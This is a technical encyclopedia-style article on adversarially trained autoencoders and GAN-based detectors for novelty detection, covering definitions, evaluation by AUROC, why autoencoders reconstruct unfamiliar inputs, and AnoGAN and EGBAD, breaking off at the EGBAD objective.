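# Adversarially trained autoencoders for novelty detection

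## Novelty detection, autoencoders and discriminators

An adversarially trained autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress and rebuild familiar data while one or two other networks, the discriminators, evaluate its rebuilt images, its compressed codes or both. Here it is used for novelty detection, which means deciding whether an input comes from the same distribution as the training data when only familiar data was available for training. The detector flags an input as novel if the autoencoder rebuilds it badly. Researchers built most of these detectors between 2017 and 2020, but the wider family of reconstruction-based methods is still current. *Deep Learning Advancements in Anomaly Detection* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists it as one of two groups of deep-learning methods from 2019 to 2024.

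### The task

An ordinary classifier needs examples of everything it has to recognise, and in many applications those examples aren't available. A factory has plenty of pictures of sound parts but few of broken ones, and the next fault may look different from all of them. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* that making anomalies on purpose is rarely an option either, since it can mean wrecking an industrial machine. A novelty detector therefore learns what familiar data looks like and treats departures from it as suspect.

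Ruff and colleagues state the task in terms of probability. Suppose familiar inputs follow a distribution with density $p^+(x)$. The anomalies are then the points where that density is very low:

$$\mathcal{A} = \{x : p^+(x) \le \tau\}$$

This only helps if most familiar data lies in a fairly small region of the space of possible inputs. That seems a safe assumption for images, since nearly every random grid of pixels looks like static and handwritten digits make up a tiny fraction of the possible grids.

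However, we have no formula for $p^+$ when the data are, say, photographs of cats. In practice, a detector computes a score $s(x)$ that should be higher for stranger inputs, and flags $x$ when $s(x) \ge \tau$, where $\tau$ is now a threshold on the score. Lowering $\tau$ reduces misses but increases false alarms. Which error is worse depends on how the detector is used. A fraud team can investigate only a limited number of cases a day, while a card company that freezes cards automatically risks losing customers with each false alarm.

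An in-class input comes from the training distribution, and a novel input comes from outside it. In-class inputs can span several categories. For example, if a detector is trained on six kinds of digit, all six are in-class.

### Several names for nearly the same thing

Researchers also use the terms anomaly detection, one-class classification and out-of-distribution detection for novelty detection, but they disagree on how these terms differ. Ruff and colleagues give an example in which cats are the familiar data, a dog is an anomaly, a cat of a rare breed is an outlier, and a cat of a new breed is a novelty. They then drop the distinction because the methods for detecting all three are essentially the same.

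Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, distinguish the tasks by what each requires, including the kind of change the detector should catch. A semantic shift introduces a new kind of thing, such as a dog among cats. A covariate shift changes how the same kind of thing looks, as when a carpet is cut or a photograph is turned into a sketch. Novelty detection looks for semantic shifts, which can be harder to see in raw pixels because a white cat may be closer in pixel values to a white dog than to a black cat. The table follows their scheme, with one-class classification added.

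| Name | Training data | Required output |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty detection | Familiar data, from one class or several | A novelty score |
| One-class classification | Familiar data from one class | Usually a yes or no |
| Anomaly detection | Familiar data, treated as one whole | A score, for semantic or covariate shift |
| Open-set recognition | Several labelled classes | The right class, or "unknown" |
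| Out-of-distribution detection | Usually several labelled classes | A rejection of novel inputs, with no loss of accuracy on the rest |
| Outlier detection | The whole mixed data set, with no separate test | The odd members of that set |

This scheme treats novelty detection and semantic anomaly detection as one problem, as does a later survey in the same line, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024). Other papers separate novelty detection from anomaly detection. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes them by the training set, which is clean in novelty detection and may contain stray anomalies in anomaly detection. *OCGAN* (Perera, Nallapati and Xiang, 2019), which presents an autoencoder with two discriminators, equates anomaly detection with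 outlier detection and warns that tools for anomaly detection and novelty detection are not interchangeable.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as "supervised". Perera, Oza and Patel (2021), in *One-Class Classification*, call the one-class problem supervised because it assumes that all the training data is normal. Ruff and colleagues regard the same setting as effectively unsupervised from a modelling point of view. The contents of the training set are therefore a better basis for comparing two papers than the word in the title.

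### The autoencoder

An autoencoder has two halves. The encoder $E$ turns an input $x$ into a latent code $z = E(x)$, a list of numbers usually much shorter than the input. The decoder $G$ turns the code back into something of the input's original size, $\hat{x} = G(E(x))$. The latent space is the space of all such codes. Training adjusts both halves to make the average reconstruction error over the $n$ training examples as small as possible:

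$$\min_{E,\,G}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert x_i - G(E(x_i)) \rVert^2$$

At test time, the same error on a new input is that input's novelty score. For images, it is usually the mean squared pixel difference, which is the squared distance above divided by a constant, the number of pixels.

In a toy example, images have four pixels in two rows of two, with brightness from 0 to 1, and every familiar image has a bright left column and a black right column. A code of one number is enough. The encoder averages the two left pixels, and the decoder sets both left pixels to that average and both right pixels to 0. For a familiar image with left pixels of 0.8 and 0.6, the code is 0.7, both reconstructed left pixels are 0.7, and the reconstruction error is (0.01 + 0.01 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.005. Swapping the columns makes the image novel. The left column is then black, so the code is 0, the decoder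 returns an entirely black image, and the error is (0.64 + 0.36 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.25, fifty times as large. Any threshold between the two errors separates the two images.

Real networks learn these rules from data and are larger, though not always by much. *ARAE* (Salehi, Arya and colleagues, 2020) encodes a handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers, through layers of 512, 256 and 128 units. The decoder mirrors those layers to reconstruct the 784 numbers using only the 128 numbers in the middle.

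The bottleneck makes it harder for the network to copy its input. Without any restriction, the best solution to the training problem is to copy every input, which gives every input a score of zero. Even with a narrow code, a trained autoencoder can still rebuild novel inputs well, and the discriminators are meant to correct this.

### The discriminator and its game

Discriminators come from the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014). A GAN consists of two networks with opposed objectives. The generator $G$ takes random numbers $z$ and turns them into an image. Those numbers come from a prior $p_z$, a simple distribution chosen in advance, such as a uniform cube or a Gaussian. The discriminator $D$ takes an image and returns a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the image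 came from the training data and not from the generator. The paper compares the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Formally the two play a minimax game:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, not the encoder. The first term increases when the discriminator gives higher outputs on real images, and the second increases when it gives lower outputs on generated ones. If it outputs 0.9 for every real image and 0.1 for every generated one, the objective is log 0.9 + log(1 − 0.1), or about −0.21, close to its upper limit of zero. If the generator improves until the discriminator outputs 0.5 for every image, the objective falls to log 0.5 + log 0.5, or about −1.39.

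That second figure is the equilibrium. Hold the generator fixed, and let $p_g$ be the distribution of the images it produces. Goodfellow and colleagues show that the best possible discriminator is

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

Where real images are three times as common as generated ones, for example, the best output is 0.75. Substituting $D^*$ into the objective gives −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between $p_{\text{data}}$ and $p_g$. This divergence measures how different the two distributions are and is zero only when they are identical, so the generator does best by matching the data exactly. $D^*(x)$ is then one half everywhere the data lies, and the discriminator can do no better than chance. The formula is undefined for an image that neither the data nor the generator would ever produce, so the theory does not determine the discriminator's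 output on a truly novel input. This matters when using that output as a novelty score.

The proof assumes that training can adjust the distributions directly. In practice, training adjusts the weights of two neural networks, and the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on GANs notes that the convergence results do not carry over to this case. Training alternates between one or more updates to the discriminator and one update to the generator. Early on, when generated images are poor and the discriminator rejects them with confidence, the second term gives the generator very little gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that the generator should then maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead, which has the same equilibrium but provides a much stronger gradient at the start.

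Joining a GAN to an autoencoder is easy because a decoder, like a generator, turns a short list of numbers into an image. $G$ therefore denotes both. An image discriminator learns to tell real training images from images the decoder produced. A latent discriminator learns to tell the encoder's codes from random samples drawn from a prior, and the encoder learns to make the two indistinguishable. In *OCGAN* the prior is uniform on a cube, with each coordinate of the code between −1 and 1. Other priors work too, if they can be sampled.

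### Two senses of "adversarial"

Here "adversarial" describes training against a discriminator that is part of the same system, whereas in the security literature it refers to an attack. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes adversarial examples as test inputs that an attacker modifies to change the model's prediction to one the attacker wants, while keeping them similar to the original. An adversarial example against a novelty detector might be an ordinary image with faint noise that raises its score above the threshold, or a novel image with noise that lowers its score below it.

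The two senses collide in the titles of papers. *ARAE* is about "adversarially robust training of autoencoders", and it has no discriminator anywhere. For each training image $x$, the method searches for a small change $\delta$ that moves the code as far as possible:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \lVert E(x+\delta) - E(x) \rVert^2 \quad \text{such that no pixel changes by more than } \epsilon$$

The autoencoder then learns to rebuild the clean image from the altered one and to keep their codes close together, which trains it against attacks. The limit $\epsilon$ was 0.2 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 0.05 for more detailed images. A detector can have either kind of adversarial training, against attacks or with a discriminator, without the other. Using a discriminator does not guarantee that the detector will resist attacks.

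### Measuring a detector

Most papers report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random novel input scores higher than a random in-class input, so one can compute it by counting pairs. Suppose three in-class inputs score 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05, and two novel inputs score 0.04 and 0.09. The novel score of 0.09 is higher than all three in-class scores, and 0.04 is higher than two of them. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

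The curve comes from varying the threshold. At 0.06, this detector catches one of the two novel inputs and raises no false alarms. At 0.04, it catches both but also flags one of the three in-class inputs. Plotting the share of novel inputs caught against the share of in-class inputs flagged, for every threshold, gives a curve with an area of 0.83 beneath it, the same number as before. A perfect detector gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5, however rare novel inputs are in the test set. This makes figures easy to compare across tests, but Ruff and colleagues caution that AUROC can look too optimistic when one group vastly outnumbers the other. For example, if one input in a thousand is novel, a false-alarm rate of one per cent means about ten false alarms for each novel input.

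Researchers usually test novelty detectors on data sets made for classification. MNIST has 70,000 greyscale images of the digits 0 to 9, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images in ten categories, each 32 by 32 pixels. The experimenter trains a detector on one class alone, then tests it on held-out images of that class mixed with images from the other nine, all of which count as novel. Repeating this for each class gives ten detectors and ten AUROC values, and papers generally report the mean. Two protocols for splitting the data are in use, so means from different papers are not always comparable. CIFAR-10 is much harder than MNIST because its objects appear in varied positions against varied backgrounds, while MNIST digits are aligned on a blank background.

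Some variants have more than one familiar class. One trains on six of the digits and treats the other four as novel. Studies of out-of-distribution detection tend to treat all of CIFAR-10 as familiar and draw novel inputs from a different data set, such as the house numbers of SVHN.

These tests are popular because they are easy to run and repeat, but a left-out class is a rather special kind of novelty, consisting of clean, well-framed pictures of some other thing. Ruff and colleagues doubt that such classes represent real anomalies well, since a test built from them may never include something as simple as added noise. A high score for telling eights from other digits is weak evidence that the same method would detect a scratch on a machine part.

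## Why autoencoders can reconstruct inputs they never saw

Training an autoencoder lowers its reconstruction error on familiar data but doesn't constrain its error on other data. Cai, Chen and Cheng (2024), in *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective*, describe this as a mismatch between the training objective and the task, which also requires high error on novel inputs.

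The CMS Collaboration, which runs a particle detector at CERN and uses autoencoders to look for unknown physics, describes the problem using two regions in *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025). Let $\mathcal{B}$ be the region that familiar data occupies, and $\mathcal{E}$ the region where the autoencoder's error is below the threshold. Successful training makes $\mathcal{E}$ cover $\mathcal{B}$ but does not prevent $\mathcal{E}$ from extending further, and any novel input in the part of $\mathcal{E}$ outside $\mathcal{B}$ goes undetected. This often happens when novel inputs are simpler than the training data. The four-pixel autoencoder in the previous section has this fault. Every familiar image had a bright left column, but the autoencoder also reconstructs an entirely black image with zero error, because it encodes the image as 0 and decodes 0 as black.

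### Zero error at any distance

How far can $\mathcal{E}$ extend beyond the data? For some autoencoders there is no limit, as Bouman and Heskes (2025) show in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*. One of their cases has two-dimensional data on the diagonal, so that every familiar point is a multiple of (1, 1). One number is enough for the code. The encoder averages the two coordinates and the decoder repeats the average:

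$$z = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{2}, \qquad \hat{x} = (z, z)$$

Suppose the training points lie on the line segment between (0, 0) and (1, 1). They all have zero error. The point (100, 100) is encoded as 100 and reconstructed as (100, 100), so its error is also zero, although it is about 140 units from the nearest training point. The point (1, 0) is only 0.7 units from the nearest possible training point, but it is encoded as 0.5 and reconstructed as (0.5, 0.5), so its mean squared error is (0.25 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.25. The detector therefore ranks the nearby point as more novel than the remote one. For any input, the error is $(x_1 - x_2)^2/4$, which depends only on the distance from the diagonal.

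The general proof starts with principal component analysis, or PCA, which finds the flat surface (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent) that fits the data best. Write each input as a row of $n$ numbers, shifted so that the data average is zero. Let $V$ be an $n \times d$ matrix whose columns are $d$ perpendicular directions of length one that span the surface. The encoder computes $xV$, a code of $d$ numbers, and the decoder multiplies the code by $V^T$. Any point on the surface has the form $a = cV^T$ for some row $c$ of $d$ numbers. Since the columns are perpendicular and have length one, $V^TV$ is the identity matrix, and so

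$$aVV^T = cV^TVV^T = cV^T = a$$

The autoencoder reconstructs every point on the surface exactly, so the error there is zero. Bouman and Heskes show that some of these points are far from the data. They project the training points onto the surface, start at the outer edge of the projections and move outward along the surface. By Pythagoras, the new point is at least as far from any training point as it is from that training point's projection, and this distance grows without limit. So for any given distance, some point with zero error lies further than that from every training example.

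Linear autoencoders behave the same way. Baldi and Hornik showed in 1989 that a fully trained one learns the same surface as PCA. Its encoder weights are $VC$ for some invertible matrix $C$ and its decoder weights are $C^{-1}V^T$, so $C$ cancels in their product and the proof still holds. Extra linear layers make no difference because they multiply out to a single matrix, and bias terms only re-centre the data. The proof assumes that training reached the best possible solution. It covers only points on the surface, and the detector still catches points that lie off it.

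### Networks with nonlinear units

Practical autoencoders are nonlinear, and most use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. On the diagonal data, this solves only half of the problem, because the line of zero error ends on one side of the data but still continues forever on the other. For example, let the code be $z = \max(0,\, (x_1+x_2)/2 + 1)$ and let the decoder subtract 1 before repeating the number. The point (100, 100) has a code of 101, and the autoencoder still reconstructs it perfectly. At (−100, −100) the unit outputs zero, so the reconstruction is (−1, −1) and the mean squared error is 9,801.

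Bouman and Heskes argue that something similar happens in larger ReLU networks. Past the edge of the data, no more units switch on or off, so the network acts as one linear map there. They don't prove this for ReLU networks in general. The encoder and decoder may also match poorly in this outer region, in which case the error eventually rises.

They tested the idea on artificial two-dimensional data, where one can plot the error at every point. The data sets were a single Gaussian cluster of 100 points, two such clusters, and a noisy banana-shaped curve. Most networks had layers of 2, 5, 1, 5 and 2 units, and a deeper one with up to 100 units per layer also learned the curve. They counted a mean squared error below 0.1 as near-perfect reconstruction.

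With ReLUs and one cluster, a region well outside the data had lower reconstruction error than much of the region the data occupied. The banana-shaped data produced even larger such regions, with both the small network and the deep one. With two clusters, the gap between them also contained a patch of low error. Bouman and Heskes suspect that the units responsible for this patch had barely changed from their random starting values.

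Sigmoid units, which flatten out for large positive and negative inputs, did better. With a single cluster, the low-error area ended where the data ended. With two clusters, a strip of low error crossed the gap between them. Many points in the strip had lower error than a good part of the training data, though none had lower error than all of it. Sigmoids are also hard to train in deep networks because their gradients shrink from layer to layer, so replacing every ReLU with a sigmoid is not a good solution.

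### Searching a digit detector for blind spots

Bouman and Heskes trained a convolutional autoencoder on some of the MNIST digits. The encoder and decoder had two layers each, and the code was only two numbers, so they could search the latent space on a grid. They decoded each grid point into an image, passed that image back through the autoencoder and measured the reconstruction error. A decoded image is a blind spot if it resembles no training digit but still has very low error.

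A network trained on 4s, 5s and 7s had a blind spot at the latent code (−4.2, −5.2). The image decoded from this code shares a few strokes with the training digits but doesn't look like any of them. Its reconstruction error was 0.014, while the best-reconstructed training image had an error of 8.47. Pixel values here run from 0 to 1, so 8.47 can't be an average over pixels, and the ratio of about 600 between the errors is more informative than either figure. Another network, trained on 0s and 1s, had a blind spot where the two classes meet in the latent space. The image decoded there is a blend of a 0 and a 1, and its error was 0.022, compared with at least 1.61 for every training image.

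Not every such region is a fault. The second network also had low error in a nearly empty area beside the 1s, but the images from that area were 1s drawn at an unusual slant, which a good detector should accept. The blind spots depended on the choice of digits and the random seed, and in some runs they disappeared after one pass through the training data and came back after the next.

These searches show that blind spots exist in a trained image network, but give little evidence of how often real inputs fall into them. The network's own decoder generated the blind-spot images, so they are unusually easy for the network to reproduce. In *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence from real images by testing the same setting, with 4s, 5s and 7s as familiar data, on the other digits. Using their own two-stage model, they set the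 threshold on image error so that only about 3% of held-out familiar images exceeded it. Averaged over 12 runs, this threshold flagged 96.5% of 2s and 87.6% of 8s, but 58.1% of 6s, 12.3% of 1s and 10.1% of 9s. The low figure for 9s may be due to their resemblance to 4s and 7s, but the low figure for 1s is more surprising.

### What lies between two eights

Perera and colleagues also had trouble with the digit 1 when they developed OCGAN. They trained a denoising autoencoder, which learns to rebuild clean images from noisy ones, only on 8s, but it also reconstructed 1s, 5s, 6s and 9s well. To see why, they moved through the latent space from the code of one 8 to the code of another and decoded points along the way. Some of the images from the middle of the path looked like a 1.

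Training controls the codes of the training images but does not directly control what the decoder produces from the codes between them. If the training images are varied, there are countless paths between their codes. When the autoencoder is given an image of the digit 1, the encoder can map it to a point on one of these paths where the decoder already produces a 1. The autoencoder then reconstructs the image well, even though the training data contained no 1s.

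This is reconstruction by interpolation. The codes lie inside the region that familiar data spans, whereas (100, 100) was far outside it. OCGAN illustrates this along one chosen path, so it doesn't show how much of the latent space has the problem. But the illustration fits a pattern that Perera and colleagues point out in earlier experiments, where detectors trained on simple digits such as 0 and 1 do well and those trained on an 8 do worse. An 8 contains the strokes of several other digits, so a network that can produce every variety of 8 has most of what it needs to produce those digits too. OCGAN's two discriminators are meant to make every point in the latent space decode to a familiar-looking image.

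### Too wide a range, or too narrow

Yamaç and colleagues describe these failures in terms of the learned range, the set of all outputs the autoencoder can produce. They model each kind of familiar input as a separate flat surface, called a component, and compare three sets. The union contains the points that lie on at least one component. The join is the smallest flat surface that contains all the components, so it also contains mixtures of points from different components. The meet contains only the points that lie on every component.

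As a small example, suppose each input has four numbers. The first is overall brightness, and the other three are the strengths of a stroke found only in 4s, a stroke found only in 5s, and a stroke found in neither. The familiar inputs are 4s, written $(b, s, 0, 0)$, and 5s, written $(b, 0, t, 0)$. The join is every point whose last number is 0, and the meet is every point whose last three numbers are 0. The table gives the distance from three inputs to each set.

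| Input | To the join | To the union | To the meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar 4: (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A mixture of 4 and 5: (1, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1.41 |
| A foreign stroke: (1, 0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the network sends each input to the nearest point of its learned range, these distances are its reconstruction errors. A range equal to the join detects the foreign stroke but misses the mixture, a failure Yamaç and colleagues call "join blindness". A range equal to the meet gives the familiar 4 the same score as the foreign stroke, and they call the tendency towards this failure "meet preference". Only a range equal to the union separates the familiar 4 from both novel inputs.

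The range of a linear autoencoder can't be just the union of the two components. The outputs of a linear map always form a flat surface, and a flat surface that contains both components also contains their mixtures. A linear autoencoder that reproduces all the familiar data therefore reproduces every such mixture too. A nonlinear network can in principle exclude the mixtures, but ordinary training does not favor this, because widening the range does not increase the reconstruction error on familiar data.

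The opposite failure comes from a code that is too small. A linear autoencoder keeps the directions in which the pooled data varies most. Suppose there are $M$ equally common components, a shared direction has variance $\sigma_W^2$, and a direction found in just one component has variance $\sigma_C^2$ within it. Under some simplifying assumptions, including that the directions specific to different components are perpendicular, the second direction contributes only $\sigma_C^2/M$ to the pooled data, because the other components don't vary along it at all. The network keeps the shared direction first whenever

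$$\sigma_W^2 > \frac{\sigma_C^2}{M}$$

With ten components, a direction specific to one component needs more than ten times the variance of a shared direction to be retained ahead of it. The details that distinguish one familiar class from another are therefore lost first.

Yamaç and colleagues checked the main predictions on toy data with two components. A linear network with a two-number code had an average error of 0.143 on familiar test points and 0.136 on anomalies, with an AUROC of 0.456, slightly worse than chance. A ReLU network with the same code size had errors of 0.244 and 1.624 and an AUROC of 1. Cutting the linear network's code to one number raised both errors to about 1.4 and lowered the AUROC to 0.422. The two components shared no direction, so the last result shows that the network lost familiar detail, but not that it prefers shared directions.

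This could plausibly explain the MNIST result. Strokes of 4s, 5s and 7s may jointly produce a 1, so a 1 may lie in the join without belonging to any of the three classes. Yamaç and colleagues found some support for this when they trained a second autoencoder on the first one's codes, using a "push-and-pull" method that penalises reproducing artificially altered inputs. The error in that latent space flagged 57.6% of the 1s.

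The geometric argument has two limits. First, the nearest-point assumption is exact for PCA, but an ordinary network may map an input to another point in its range, which makes the error larger than the distance. Second, each component in the flat model behind these proofs extends forever, so the union of the diagonal data includes (100, 100), and even an ideal detector in this model would accept it. Yamaç and colleagues treat both interpolation and extrapolation as signs of too wide a range, but the flat model accounts for mixtures much better than for remote inputs. Real familiar data occupies a bounded piece of each surface, so a good detector has to learn where that piece ends.

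### Do autoencoders learn to copy?

A different explanation is that the network learns to copy its input. *A Unified Model for Multi-class Anomaly Detection* (You, Cui and colleagues, 2022) calls this the "identical shortcut". The paper aimed to build one detector for all 15 categories of MVTec-AD, a collection of photographs of products and materials with and without defects. Its networks reconstructed features rather than pixels. Features are numbers that a separate, already trained image network computes from each photograph.

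You et al. trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a transformer on features of defect-free products, and measured defect detection every ten passes through the data. In all three, detection improved to a peak and then fell severely while the training error kept shrinking. When they turned the reconstructed features back into images, the defects were still visible. They explain this using a single layer, which computes $y = xw + b$. If $w$ becomes the identity matrix and $b$ becomes zero, the layer returns any input unchanged, including its defects.

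They also trained the fully connected network on each category separately, and detection then kept improving as the error fell. The network trained on all 15 categories had a lower training error than these networks but much worse detection. You et al. conclude that copying becomes the easier solution when the familiar data varies widely.

Many researchers warn that autoencoders can learn to copy their input straight to the output. Barker, Bhowmik and colleagues corrupt the training images to prevent this in *Robust Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection via Adversarially Learned Continuous Noise Corruption*. *Continuous Memory Representation for Anomaly Detection* (2024) describes the same problem in detectors that cover several classes. According to *ShortcutBreaker* (2025), few methods address the problem explicitly, and those that add noise have limited effect on complex medical and industrial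 data.

Cai and colleagues reject the diagnosis because it doesn't account for the size of the code. Their network maps a layer of $D$ numbers to a code of $d$ numbers, then to another layer of $D$ numbers. If both steps are treated as linear, copying requires the product of a $D \times d$ matrix and a $d \times D$ matrix to equal the identity. This gives $D^2$ equations in $2Dd$ unknown weights, and Cai and colleagues conclude that there is no solution if $d < D/2$. Their condition is stricter than necessary, because the product has rank at most $d$ and so can't be the identity for any $d$ below $D$.

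The two groups tested networks that compress by very different amounts. You et al. hardly compressed their features, which had 272 numbers at each of 14 × 14 positions. Their fully connected network kept 256 numbers per position, or about 50,000 per image, and their convolutional network kept 128 per position, or about 25,000 per image. Cai et al. compared detection using codes of 1 to 128 numbers for a whole image. Copying is a reasonable explanation for the networks You et al. tested, but it is impossible with codes as small as those Cai et al. used.

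Cai and colleagues concede that a small code doesn't settle the matter, since their own networks still rebuilt some abnormal regions. They explain this in terms of information. An ideal code would hold everything about the healthy anatomy in a scan and nothing about a lesion, but ordinary training enforces only the first half. Shrinking the code is a crude way of enforcing the second. They tried it on two sets of chest X-rays (RSNA and VinDr-CXR) and two of brain scans (Brain Tumor and BraTS2021), with these AUROC values:

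| Numbers in the code | RSNA | VinDr-CXR | Brain Tumor | BraTS2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.605 | 0.486 | 0.865 | 0.805 |
| 32 | 0.628 | 0.525 | 0.871 | 0.821 |
| 16 | 0.675 | 0.564 | 0.859 | 0.826 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.613 | 0.708 | 0.794 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.594 | 0.366 | 0.728 |

A code of four numbers worked best for the X-rays, while the two sets of brain scans needed 32 and 16. With a code of one number, the Brain Tumor detector scored well below chance, meaning it tended to rebuild scans with tumours better than healthy ones. *MedIAnomaly* (2024), a comparison of detectors for medical images, likewise found that a narrow code helps with local anomalies and that more varied familiar data needs a larger one. The right size is hard to choose in practice. Cai and colleagues chose theirs using the test results, which requires known anomalies, and they acknowledge this limitation.

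The right code size improves the average result, but it does not remove the failures that Bouman and Heskes describe. If we extend the diagonal example to four coordinates and keep a code of one number, $d = 1$ is below $D/2 = 2$, so the network can't copy arbitrary inputs. It still reconstructs (100, 100, 100, 100) with zero error. Bouman and Heskes chose codes of two numbers for the MNIST networks, whose images have 784 pixels, to rule out the identical shortcut. A small code limits the number of directions in which outputs can vary, but not how far they can go in those directions or what the decoder produces between familiar codes.

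An autoencoder's error on familiar data may look normal even if the network also reconstructs some novel inputs well. Bouman and Heskes therefore advise searching every trained autoencoder for novel inputs with low error before relying on it. A grid search is enough when the code has only two numbers. For larger codes, they suggest a gradient-based search like those used to construct adversarial examples.

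## Earlier detectors built on GANs

Autoencoder training does not check the images decoded from codes that lie between those of the training images, whereas a GAN's discriminator evaluates images generated from codes across the whole prior. A generator trained on familiar data should therefore produce familiar-looking images from nearly any code in the prior, which would prevent many of the failures in the previous section. However, a GAN has no encoder, so a detector must first find a code for the image it is testing, and the early GAN-based detectors differ mainly in how they do this.

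### AnoGAN

Schlegl, Seeböck and colleagues (2017) introduced AnoGAN in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Generative Adversarial Networks to Guide Marker Discovery*. To their knowledge, it was the first use of a GAN for novelty detection. They wanted to find signs of disease in retinal scans without labelled examples of disease. The scans came from optical coherence tomography, which uses reflected light to image cross-sections of the retina. They cut a million patches of 64 by 64 pixels from 270 scans of healthy eyes and trained a convolutional GAN on these patches alone.

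To test an image $x$, AnoGAN starts from a random code and generates an image from it. A loss measures how far the generated image is from $x$, and the gradient of the loss shows how to change the code. Only the code changes, while the weights of both networks stay fixed. After 500 steps the search stops. The loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_R(z) = \sum \lvert x - G(z) \rvert, \qquad \mathcal{L}_D(z) = \sum \lvert f(x) - f(G(z)) \rvert$$

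The residual loss $\mathcal{L}_R$ adds up the differences between pixels. The discrimination loss $\mathcal{L}_D$ compares features, where $f$ is the output of an intermediate layer of the discriminator. The search minimises a weighted sum of the two, and the value of that sum at the final code $z_{500}$ is the novelty score:

$$A(x) = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_R(z_{500}) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_D(z_{500})$$

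Schlegl and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1 after earlier experiments on pictures of faces. The two sums have different numbers of terms and different scales, so this setting doesn't mean that pixels make up 90% of the score.

The test set had 8,192 patches from ten healthy and ten diseased cases, and a patch counted as novel if experts had marked even one pixel of it as retinal fluid. AnoGAN's AUROC was 0.89. At the best threshold on the test ROC curve, it detected 73% of the patches with fluid and flagged 11% of the others. Some of that 11% may have been abnormal, since the experts had marked only fluid and AnoGAN also picked out small bright lesions.

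Most of the performance came from the pixel term. The AUROC was still 0.88 when the loss used the discriminator's final output instead of its features, as in an earlier method for filling in missing parts of images. Skipping the search and applying the discriminator directly to the test image gave 0.72.

Schlegl and colleagues also tested an adversarially trained convolutional autoencoder of similar depth, with the same definition of the score. It needed no search, but its AUROC was only 0.73. They report that such autoencoders "tend to over-adapt on anomalous images", which here meant rebuilding the fluid too well. This was an early sign that adding a discriminator does not by itself stop an autoencoder from rebuilding novel inputs, although a result from one autoencoder on one data set is little evidence about the later designs.

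### What the search prevents, and its costs

AnoGAN's generator takes a code as input, and the test image affects the output only by guiding the choice of that code. A lesion can therefore appear in the output only if some code produces one. If none does, the search ends at a similar patch without the lesion, and subtracting this patch from the test image shows where the lesion is.

The four-pixel images from the first section show how this helps. Suppose the left pixels of familiar images always have a brightness between 0.5 and 1. A generator could draw one number $z$ uniformly from that range and set both left pixels to $z$ and both right pixels to 0. The autoencoder rebuilt an all-black image perfectly, but the closest image this generator can make with $z$ in that range has left pixels of 0.5, so the mean squared error is (0.25 + 0.25 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.125. The familiar image with left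 pixels of 0.8 and 0.6 still has an error of only 0.005, at $z = 0.7$.

The protection disappears if the search leaves the prior. In this example, gradient descent would move $z$ from 0.5 down to 0, and the black image would again have zero error. AnoGAN's loss contains no penalty for leaving the prior. Schlegl and colleagues meant the discrimination loss to keep the generated image among the familiar ones, but its formula pulls the generated features towards those of the test image, even when that image is novel. Codes inside the prior can also produce unfamiliar images. A generator is continuous, so if it generates both 1s and 7s from one connected prior, some codes between them must produce blends.

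The most obvious drawback is that the search is slow, because every step requires a forward and a backward pass through the generator. In later measurements on small colour images, AnoGAN took over ten seconds for a batch of 32, or about a third of a second per image. *Anomaly detection with Wasserstein GAN* (2018) reports that taking fewer steps saves time but gives a worse match, in a similar search with a generator trained on the digits 1 to 9. More than half of the 0s had errors well separated from those of the other test digits, but a large minority did not.

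More steps don't always help, since the search can stop at a poor code. For example, a generator might draw a vertical bar at a position set by $z$. If the test image has a bar on the far left and the search starts with one on the far right, moving the bar slightly changes which pixels are wrong but not how many. The pixel loss is flat there, so its gradient doesn't indicate which way to move the bar. A loss on features can help if they respond to position more smoothly than pixels do. Running the search from several starting codes can also help, but it takes several times as much computation.

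Finally, the generator may be unable to produce some in-class images, especially under mode collapse. A rare but healthy retina can then get a high anomaly score however long the search runs. A GAN's objective, unlike an autoencoder's, has no term that penalises poor reconstruction of each training image. *A Survey on GANs for Anomaly Detection* (2019) lists among AnoGAN's weaknesses that its training objective does not account for the later need to map images back to codes.

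### EGBAD: learning the code during training

Zenati, Foo and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient GAN-Based Anomaly Detection*, replaced the search with an encoder. Their method, EGBAD, uses a bidirectional GAN, or BiGAN, which trains an encoder alongside the generator. The discriminator takes an image and a code together and has to tell which network completed the pair. One kind of pair is a real image with the encoder's code for it, and the other is a random code with the generator's image from it. The objective is the usual GAN objective applied to pairs:

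$$\min_{G,E}\max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x, E(x))] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z), z))]$$

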